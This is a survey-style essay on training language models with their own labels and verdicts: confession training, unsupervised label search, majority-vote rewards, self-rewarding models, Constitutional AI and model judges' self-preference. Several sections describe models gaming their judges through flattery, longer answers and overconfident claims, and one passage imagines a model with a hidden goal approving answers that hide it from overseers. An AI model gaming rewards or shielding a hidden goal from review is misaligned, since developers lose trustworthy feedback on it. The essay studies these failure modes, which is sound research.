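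The researchers had each Qwen model write new replies to the prompts in the Anthropic study's honesty data, where Claude had written the original replies. They gave Qwen the deceptive instructions and explicitly asked it to admit to them. Training on Qwen's replies generally worked better than training on Claude's, perhaps because Qwen's were closer to what the models would normally write.

Some of that advantage may have come from filtering. For the larger Qwen model, the researchers also filtered one of the new datasets to keep only prompts that the model would normally have answered dishonestly. Marks considers this condition essential, so the filter could have helped as much as the change of author. The researchers also compared the datasets on only ten development questions, which is a small basis for a general conclusion.

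The dataset they finally chose for both models, adapted from the data of Dietz and colleagues, makes authorship look even less important. It was the most effective training text for the larger Qwen model, yet that model had written only the answers under review, some of them deceptive, and Claude had written the confessions. This fits the experiments of Li and colleagues, where the same confessions had a large effect if the model had learned to commit the errors itself and a much smaller one if the errors were only in the conversation.

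After this training, the smaller Qwen model revealed 73% of the suppressed facts over ten answers to each question, up from 26%. Neither the prompts nor the confessions covered the censored topics, so the training can't have taught it those facts. The training may have worked partly by weakening the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, because ordinary chat answers from the Alpaca data also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Training on the same Alpaca questions with new answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, didn't make them more truthful.

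The untrained Qwen models also show that confessions can be an unreliable source of labels. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's and asked for a verdict, both models detected their own falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. When the researchers asked directly whether the previous response had contained anything inaccurate, the larger model did well but admitted to more faults that weren't there. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A developer would have gotten better training data by presenting the answers as another model's than by asking for confessions.

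Barak and colleagues hope that a model can report its own misconduct more accurately than another model's, because it has access to the internal activity behind its own answers, but they have not yet tested this. A test would need faults whose causes don't appear in the text, because the original Llama did as well as the subject model on faults that a reader could see.

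## Using the model's agreement with itself as the label

Most of the methods described so far need a reference answer, which the writer could not supply for twenty of the hundred questions. A developer can still check whether the model agrees with itself, for example whether it names the same mayor in every sample or gives consistent verdicts on many related claims. R-Tuning-U and the confidence ranking by Tian and colleagues used such agreement to estimate how sure a model was. Several groups have since used it as the label, counting whatever the model agrees on as correct.

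### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label whole datasets without any reference answers, then fine-tuned the models on those labels. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Each item in a dataset is a claim, such as "5 + 5 = 10", that needs the label True or False. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

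score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term is called mutual predictability. To compute it, the team leaves out one labelled claim, puts all the others in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. Suppose the labels so far are True for "5 + 5 = 8", True for "3 + 4 = 7" and False for "5 + 5 = 10". The model probably knows no rule that produces this pattern, so each label is hard to guess from the others. Swapping the labels on the two claims about 5 + 5 makes all three easy to guess, because they now follow correct arithmetic.

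Labelling every claim True would also make the labels easy to guess. The second term penalizes this with simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, or that two responses can't each be better than the other.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so the search starts with about eight claims labelled at random and adds others one at a time. Each new claim gets the label the model rates most likely given the existing ones. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score. It accepts any change that raises the total score, and accepts one that lowers it by d with probability exp(−d/T). T shrinks during the search, so the program can undo early mistakes but becomes less likely to accept a lower score. Even when the team made all the starting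 labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### Against reference labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on three kinds of labels and compared their accuracy on new items.

| | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
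| Alpaca: which response is better? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Each of Alpaca's training labels came from one crowd worker, while the correct answers on the test came from a majority vote of four people, so ICM's lead there is over noisy labels. The blog post task is more like the ten questions that only the model could answer. Five hired annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time on a sample of the test, so their labels would have hidden most of what the model could do.

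The model also learned more from ICM's labels than from a set with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. Self-generated labels have had this advantage throughout, but it also means that the remaining errors are ones the model already tends to make, and training on them does not correct that tendency.

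In the most ambitious test, reported in the June 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a chat assistant. They first used it to label 6,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of almost 400,000 pairs, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model picked the better response 75.0% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels for the same data. They then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model as the judge, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the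 time.

A later version replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

ICM can find only a concept that is already salient to the model, meaning one that it readily uses to make sense of the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. They gave Llama 70B pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because agreement among the model's labels could not reveal a standard for good poems other than the model's own.

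### How much of the gain comes from agreement

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried to find out which part of ICM makes it work. They began by putting a few claims with random labels into the prompt. Although these labels contain no information about the truth, they closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. It seems that a base model can often do much of a task once it has seen the format.

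They then tried a similar method that needs less compute than ICM. The model labelled some claims, the researchers removed contradictions, and the model used the results as examples in its prompt to label more claims. Fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91–99% of the improvement that correct labels gave. This suggests that ICM's elaborate scoring adds little on these datasets, and that the datasets are easy for methods of this kind.

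Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA result used some information from the reference labels. They report that ICM's consistency rule for this dataset forced answers with the same true label to share a predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome and Moscow are among the false answers, so the rule requires them to share a label. If the model knows that one of them is wrong, the rule makes it label the others correctly too.

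When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished labelling 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

The amount of data mattered too. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, but most of the unsupervised methods that need less compute didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a longer run with correct labels can teach a model something new, while training on its own labels can only bring out what it already had.

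### Agreement about the wrong thing

The sun poems showed that ICM fails when the concept we want isn't salient. The failure is more dangerous when another concept in the dataset is more salient than truth. The labels will then be consistent and easy to predict from one another, but they will track that concept instead of truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built such datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested the prompting method that takes less compute than ICM, along with several probes that find a direction in the model's internal activity without labels, but they didn't test ICM itself. In one dataset, each school mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points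 for most methods. It fell by less than 5 points for most methods when the researchers instead added stray punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. The researchers think people's opinions are more salient to the model than punctuation.

Each political statement in another dataset had one label for whether it was true and another for its political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

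The methods also failed to separate questions that have an answer from questions that don't. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with statements of political values, which they wanted the methods to score midway between true and false. All the unsupervised methods gave the political statements scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. Using those scores as confidence labels would teach the model to assert opinions as facts.

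### A majority vote as the reward

A simpler way to use agreement is to have the model answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this for reinforcement learning on the test questions, without their answers. The model samples a group of answers, and each earns 1 point if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. They report that training was stable, that the results came close to those from training on the true answers, and that the trained model could do better than the original model's majority vote. A month later, Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, described much the same method. They expect the reward to be useful as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer.

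Whether that condition holds depends on the question. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it five times, each time with an independent chance p of being right. The majority is right if at least three answers are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the chance p that a single answer is right is 60%, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, but if p is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, less often than a single answer. With 25 answers, the figures are about 85% and 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the general result that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as samples are added, provided p is above one half.

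The same arithmetic gives each answer's expected reward. A right answer matches the majority if at least two of the other four are also right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority right | Average reward for a right answer | Average reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.92 |

When the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, wrong answers get more reward, so training makes them more likely. Once the chance of a right answer has dropped to 30%, the difference in reward is larger still, and training pushes the model further towards always being wrong. If the chance starts at 60%, the same process pushes the model towards always being right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the most likely answer at the start ends up with a probability of 1, whether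 or not it is true.

This explains both the early gains and the damage. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 70 test questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other 30. Training would raise its average score from 54% to 70%. But it would lose the 12 right answers it used to give, on average, on the 30 harder questions, and each of those questions would now get the same wrong answer in every sample. A developer could no longer use repeated sampling to tell which questions the model knows, because all twenty samples would match on every question.

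This method works better on mathematics than on two-way questions because wrong answers to math problems tend to scatter. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer still wins the vote as long as no single wrong answer is as common. A widespread myth concentrates the wrong answers on one choice, which can then win. *MS-TTRL* (2026) discusses questions with several right answers, where the vote rewards only the most frequent one.

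Training on a majority vote can also teach a model to give the same answer regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5 3B trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to entirely different problems. Its reasoning contained the correct 68.4 grams for a problem about preparing a sugar solution, and the correct formula for one about the top speed of a wheel. Both times the model ignored this knowledge and answered 0, and it received the full reward because all its samples agreed. This is the same shortcut as labelling every claim True, and a plain majority vote has no penalty to prevent it.

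The collapse has appeared in more than one run. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained three Qwen models on a set of mathematics problems and found that accuracy under majority voting fell sharply in all three. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists Shafayat and colleagues' study among several that report a collapse, and says it is not yet settled when training without labels works. It adds that some reported gains may come from test questions in the pretraining data, or from rewards unrelated to correctness. Wen and colleagues raise the same concern about Qwen models, which can improve on benchmarks even when the rewards are random.

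### Problems that the model writes for itself

Majority voting still needs someone to supply the questions. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave small Gemma 4 models only the names of topics, such as "college mathematics". For each topic, each model wrote a problem, a worked solution and an answer.

The researchers kept a problem only if the model reached the same answer twice more, once when solving the problem again from scratch and once when solving a paraphrase of it. They then had the model in training (the student) try each remaining problem several times and dropped the problem if every attempt gave the stored answer, since the student had little left to learn from it.

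The student next writes its own solution, seeing only the question. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads the question together with the stored solution and answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's text. Training reduces

loss = average over tokens of D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. This is a form of the on-policy distillation described earlier, except that the teacher knows no more than the student apart from what is in its prompt. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change slowly. Without the averaging, nearly all of the improvement vanished.

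Sick and colleagues compared this with SFT on the answers in the same generated data and with reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with those answers. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks when the models answered directly and over four when they reasoned first.

| | Before training | SFT | RL | On-Policy Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, direct answers | 38.3% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
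| Gemma 4 E2B, reasoning first | 58.4% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, direct answers | 46.1% | 50.9% | 47.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning first | 71.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.0% |

The scores are the teacher's, so part of the lead may come from the averaging. On MMLU, the smaller model's teacher scored 1.8 points higher than its student.

The team also turned off both filters and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones. When three quarters of the answers were wrong, SFT scored 33.1% on MMLU, below the untrained model's 37.5%. On-Policy Self-Training scored 40.8%, only 1.9 points less than without the added errors. SFT trains the model to copy every answer, including the wrong ones, whereas On-Policy Self-Training gives the answer to the teacher as a hint, which affects the teacher's output less when it is less plausible to the teacher.

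That protection is weakest against the model's own mistaken beliefs, the errors that matter most here, because they won't look implausible to the teacher as a planted wrong answer often will. Suppose the model names Smith as the mayor in eight answers out of ten, when the mayor was Jones. It will probably write a question with Smith as the answer, then answer Smith again to both the original question and the paraphrase. A few of the student's attempts will name someone else, so the question also passes the second filter. The teacher, given Smith as the answer, then pushes the student towards saying Smith every time. The researchers acknowledge that their check measures consistency rather than correctness, and that consistent errors still enter training.

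### What stops the decline

Stopping training early is the obvious remedy, but finding the best point to stop requires correct answers to measure against. For this reason, Shrivastava and colleagues decided it would be unfair to report the best point of an unsupervised run, and Sick and colleagues list a stopping rule that needs no labels as future work. The loss from stopping late varied widely between the two studies. Sick and colleagues' smaller model reached its best MMLU score, 47.7%, after seven rounds of writing problems and training on them, and still scored 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. Shrivastava and colleagues' run of ICM on Alpaca fell almost 30 points from its peak.

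A small set of labelled questions, held out from training, would solve part of the problem. With 100 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 70% is about 9 points either way. A set that size would catch a fall from 75% to 46% but could easily miss one from 65% to 60%. Canavan and colleagues warn that where people can't supply even a few labels, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

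Easier problems should help because the model starts above one half on more of them and people can label them, but the evidence is mixed. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled size comparisons and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, this probe had a ranking score of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, and no method without labels scored above 0.75. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored only 0.67. Like most of the other methods, it also followed political leaning instead of truth on the political statements.

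Some remedies slow the feedback without adding outside information. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the collapse on large datasets by generating the labels once and never updating them, but the extra data brought no improvement. *Co-rewarding* has the model also answer a rephrased version of each question, and voting accuracy stayed stable where it declined under ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing won't expose a myth that the model repeats in any wording, because it only exposes answers that depend on the wording.

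Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error, both present in the voting example. A wrong majority among five answers is due to chance if the model is right 60% of the time, and more samples make it rarer. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the wrong majority reflects the answer the model usually gives, and more samples make it more common. Their method reduces the harm from chance errors by making smaller updates where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They conclude that errors the model makes consistently generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

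Outside labels helped where Wen and colleagues could compare them directly with ICM labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with ICM labels was more accurate than one trained on 512 human labels, by 6% on average, but less accurate than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The advantage of the 5,000 human labels was clearest on two hard sets of test questions, one about chat and one about mathematics, where the model trained on them was right 66% of the time and most of the reward models were close to guessing.

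## The model as judge of its own answers

A majority vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers match. Two biographies of the same mayor won't match, so a developer needs something that can read and grade longer answers. The cheapest option is to use the model itself.

*Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2021) proposes the simplest version. A developer asks a language model some questions, asks a second copy of the model whether the answers are truthful, and trains the first copy to give answers that the second rates as more truthful. The method needs a list of questions but no human labels. Greenblatt called the idea extremely naive and presumed that it would improve truthfulness only a little. He thought the model would probably learn to style its answers to look more truthful to itself, and he wondered whether any real gain would carry over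 to questions outside the training set.

Judging is difficult because the judge has the same weights as the writer, so it has to catch errors that it would have made itself. Greenblatt also suggested giving the judge passages that the writer didn't have, from a source such as Wikipedia, then training it to reach the same verdicts without the passages.

### Written principles in place of human labels

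In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model's judgments of its own answers to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful. They began with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to say what was harmful about its reply and to rewrite the reply to fix that. They repeated this four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

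In the next stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model (usually a pretrained one) took both answers and one of the principles as input, and assigned each answer a probability of being the less harmful one. These probabilities were the training labels for a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The model's judgments replaced human ones only for harm. People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and the sample critiques and comparisons that showed the model what to do. They also labeled 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, which the team mixed into the preference model's training data.

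Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, however. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, but the other assistant had learned to be evasive from older labels, collected when workers often rewarded evasion.

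The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when asked for a rewrite without a critique. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites later evidence that asking a model to try again can account for gains that researchers had credited to its critiques.

Harm is relatively easy for a model to judge in its own answers. The model needs only the text and the principle to see that the advice about the wifi app is harmful, but the text of "The mayor was Smith" doesn't show whether the answer is right.

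### Three rounds of self-reward

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stayed fixed while the assistant trained against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers, so that its judging could improve along with its writing. They started with Llama 2 70B and human answers from Open Assistant, as in the FLAME experiments. They added 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model had scored several answers out of five and its ranking had agreed with that of human volunteers. SFT on both sets produced the first model in the series.

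This model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and scored each answer three times. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced the second model. The second model then wrote and scored answers in the same way, and training on 6,942 of its pairs produced the third.

| | SFT on human answers only | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
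|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | not given | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human ranking of two answers | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to Model 1 | not given | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions score | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

Over two rounds of self-reward, the win rate doubled, and the model's agreement with human rankings rose by 3.0 points without any further examples of judging. Most of the improvement in judging came from the examples that agreed with human rankings, which raised agreement by 13.6 points.

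The last row of the table matters more for factual questions. The score on Natural Questions fell by 3.6 points over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues say that results on such benchmarks were roughly unchanged, and that some decline is to be expected because the training prompts had little to do with them. The scoring instructions may also have contributed, because they included points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but no separate point for truth. They also called for the judge to use web search, which it could not do.

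Although the model supplied its own rewards, the experiment also relied on other models. GPT-4 decided the win rates, Claude 2 helped choose when to stop each round of training, and a chat version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's about whether the model was improving. They called the results preliminary because they had run only three iterations in a single setting.

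### A judge in production

The models in those two papers were much weaker than current ones. By mid-2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used the same idea to train Kimi K2, a commercial model with a trillion parameters. During training, Kimi K2 judged its own answers to requests that no program can check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions.

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs. It had learned to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. The critic used three sets of written criteria: core ones such as clarity, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria people wrote for particular kinds of request. It could also weigh most of these against its own inclinations.

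Meanwhile, K2 was training on mathematics, programming and other tasks with answers that a program could check. Moonshot used K2's latest attempts at these tasks, along with the results of the checks, to keep updating the critic. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this was meant to keep improving the critic's accuracy in judging the current version of the writer. A critic trained on answers from an earlier version may not recognize new kinds of errors.

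It is less clear how far the lessons carry over. A critic that has seen many failed proofs may get better at spotting gaps in arguments, including those in essays, but it won't learn facts from the proofs, such as who was mayor in 1931. Moonshot used a different reward for claims that should rest on a document or a tool's output. This reward came from a judge trained to find sentences without supporting evidence in the context.

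The rules against reward hacking suggest what K2 had been doing to get higher scores from its critic. One forbids opening with a compliment such as "Good question!", and another forbids explaining why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, because the criteria penalized hedges such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded a single decisive answer. The report also gives K2's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as 31.0%. With accuracy that low, K2 should often hedge on such questions, which the criteria discouraged.

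### Favouring its own text

The best-known fault of model judges is self-preference, the tendency to score their own outputs higher than the quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether self-preference depends on a model's ability to recognize its own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary beside one from another source and asked either which was better or which it had written.

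GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could pick out its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and the better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Training on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, also changed recognition and preference, and those models showed the same relationship between the two.

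The researchers say that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. They did rule out one alternative, that fine-tuning had made the models' summaries better. In another test they labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. The verdicts were also noisy, since reversing the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

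A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models were mostly right to favour their own answers. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models tended to choose them more often than weaker models chose theirs, particularly on mathematics and exam questions.

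Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model can pick its own wrong answer without being biased towards itself. A model that gets a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may choose between two answers almost at random, so it will pick its own about half the time. To control for this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from a different model and asked the judge to choose again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

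They repeated four earlier studies with this correction, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Their figures for the Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, show why the correction matters.

| Size of the judge (parameters) | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
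| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest models chose almost at random, which made them look the most biased before the correction. The larger models made fewer mistakes of this kind, but the share caused by favouring their own text grew with model size, to more than half in the largest model. This trend is worrying for self-training, although the evidence covers only one family of models and one set of prompts. Three other language models decided by majority vote which answers were "inferior", so any error they all shared would have counted as the truth.

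Hiding who wrote an answer seems to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when they removed all signs of who had made a choice. When they labelled choices of equal quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. The task had no correct answer and no prose style to recognize, so a judge of essays might still identify its own writing without a label.

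Self-preference in this sense matters less in the training methods described above than people often assume, because Yuan and colleagues' model and Kimi K2 both ranked several of their own answers against one another, and a bonus that every answer receives can't change the order. It matters when a judge compares the model's answers with human ones, or accepts every answer that scores above a fixed threshold.

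A subtler version could still affect the ranking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how model judges tend to rate text as better when they find it more probable. If the writer usually writes that the mayor was Smith and occasionally writes Jones, such a judge will score Smith higher. Its score would then be another measure of how consistently the model answers, with the same weakness as ranking biographies by the model's own confidence.

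### Errors that writer and judge share

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A judge passes 95% of the right answers, and the developer trains on everything it passes. How good that training set is depends on how many of the 30 wrong answers also get through. If a share r of the answers is right, and the judge passes a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

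share of accepted answers that are right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Judge that shares many of the writer's errors (b = 60%) | 66.5 | 18 | 79% |
| Judge that shares few of them (b = 20%) | 66.5 | 6 | 92% |

The two judges treat right answers identically, so testing them only on right answers wouldn't reveal the difference between them. On harder questions, where only 30 of the 100 answers are right, 40% of the answers accepted by the judge that shares the writer's errors would be right, compared with 67% for the other judge. A judge that shares the writer's errors gives the least protection on the subjects the model knows least about.

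Judges from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or an architecture.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked at judges specifically. In a panel of ten, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which may sound low. But the standard formula for correlated measurements,

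effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

with n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, gives about 3.5, and that is also their estimate. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation had ignored the shared errors.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models", which do the same grading more cheaply. The language models also made nearly all of one product's confident errors. The study can't show whether this overlap came from similar training data, judges reading the criteria too literally, or unstated conventions among the human raters whose scores defined an error.

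### Writing for the judge

The six wrong answers that the stricter judge accepted are unlikely to be a random sample of the 30. They might cite an invented source, for example, or sound confident. After training on the accepted set, more of the model's wrong answers will be of this kind, so the same judge will accept more than 20% of them. If the judge accepts 98% of confident wrong answers and 95% of right answers, reinforcement learning will favour the confident wrong ones.

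Bai and colleagues saw an example of this when they trained the constitutional assistant for too long. It began to add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts, and some replies became overly harsh. The preference model probably rated each such line as harmless and kind, and it scored one reply at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across replies. The team got more varied answers by rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction. They also used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, rather than just 0 or 1. When that model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the team got better behaviour by clamping them between 40% and 60%.

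A model may also learn to raise its own scores by writing longer answers. After two rounds of self-reward, Yuan and colleagues' model wrote answers more than twice as long as before, and they acknowledge that judges tend to score longer answers higher. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but their data can't show how much, because GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may also favor longer answers. Longer factual answers can also contain more false claims, as they did in the FLAME experiments.

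In the confession experiment with the judge that couldn't count, anyone could spot the deception by counting words, but a developer would need to check the facts to notice deception in a biography of an obscure mayor.

### Amplified faults, and the case for judging

A general argument against model feedback is that a model's faults affect its verdicts as well as its answers, so each round of training on those verdicts could strengthen the faults. A model inclined to flatter users may also give flattering answers high marks. In the worst case, a model with a hidden goal could approve answers that serve the goal and reject any that would expose it. Bai and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that AI supervision could work if the supervisor remains aligned and its abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and they warn that automating decisions may obscure them.

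The usual reply is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Roytburg and colleagues compare model judges to a student who can't produce an answer in an exam but may still pick it out of a list. Constitutional AI relies on the same difference. The assistant that recommended the wifi app could explain, when asked, why the recommendation was wrong. On the first 221 of their test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues found that models could identify the better reply well over 90% of the time.

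A model's feedback on its own answers corrects a fault that affects only how it answers, but amplifies one that also affects how it judges. The assistant had a habit of complying with harmful requests, but it could still recognize harm, so its judgments could correct the habit. If it had seen nothing wrong with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it would have approved its own reply helping someone do it.

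Judging a factual answer is somewhat easier for a model than writing one. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognize a stored fact in multiple-choice form when they couldn't recall it, so a judge may well reject "Smith" if the correct name, "Jones", is somewhere in its weights. If the name was never there, the judge has no more information than the writer did. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues saw small gains in mathematics and logical reasoning, which led them to think their training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

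### Choosing a remedy

Replacing the judge with a different model is the easiest change, but it has the weakest support. Suppose a developer adds a second judge with the same pass rates as the one that passed 60% of the wrong answers, and keeps only answers that both accept. If the judges' errors are independent, 85% of the training set is right, but if they make the same errors, the figure stays at 79%. The evidence on correlated errors puts most real pairs somewhere in between. A judge from another developer should do better than one from the same family, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured their own family even after adjustment for quality. It also cites evidence that judges favour any model that behaves similarly to them, so a judge from another developer may still be biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's post-training data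 influences its self-preference, so a developer has reason to check that data before choosing a judge.

Refreshing the judge addresses a different problem, which is that the writer finds answers that fool it. Moonshot refreshes its critic continuously, using results from checkable tasks. *Reward Engine* describes a more cautious method for models that use tools. The method tests a reward on counterexamples before using it and repairs any failures. It accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases correctly, then freezes the reward during use. Freezing makes scores from different days comparable but gives the writer a fixed target. Continuous updating avoids this, but the writer and judge may drift together. The checkable tasks limit that drift for mathematics and code, and probably much less for biographies. I know of no direct comparison between the two approaches.

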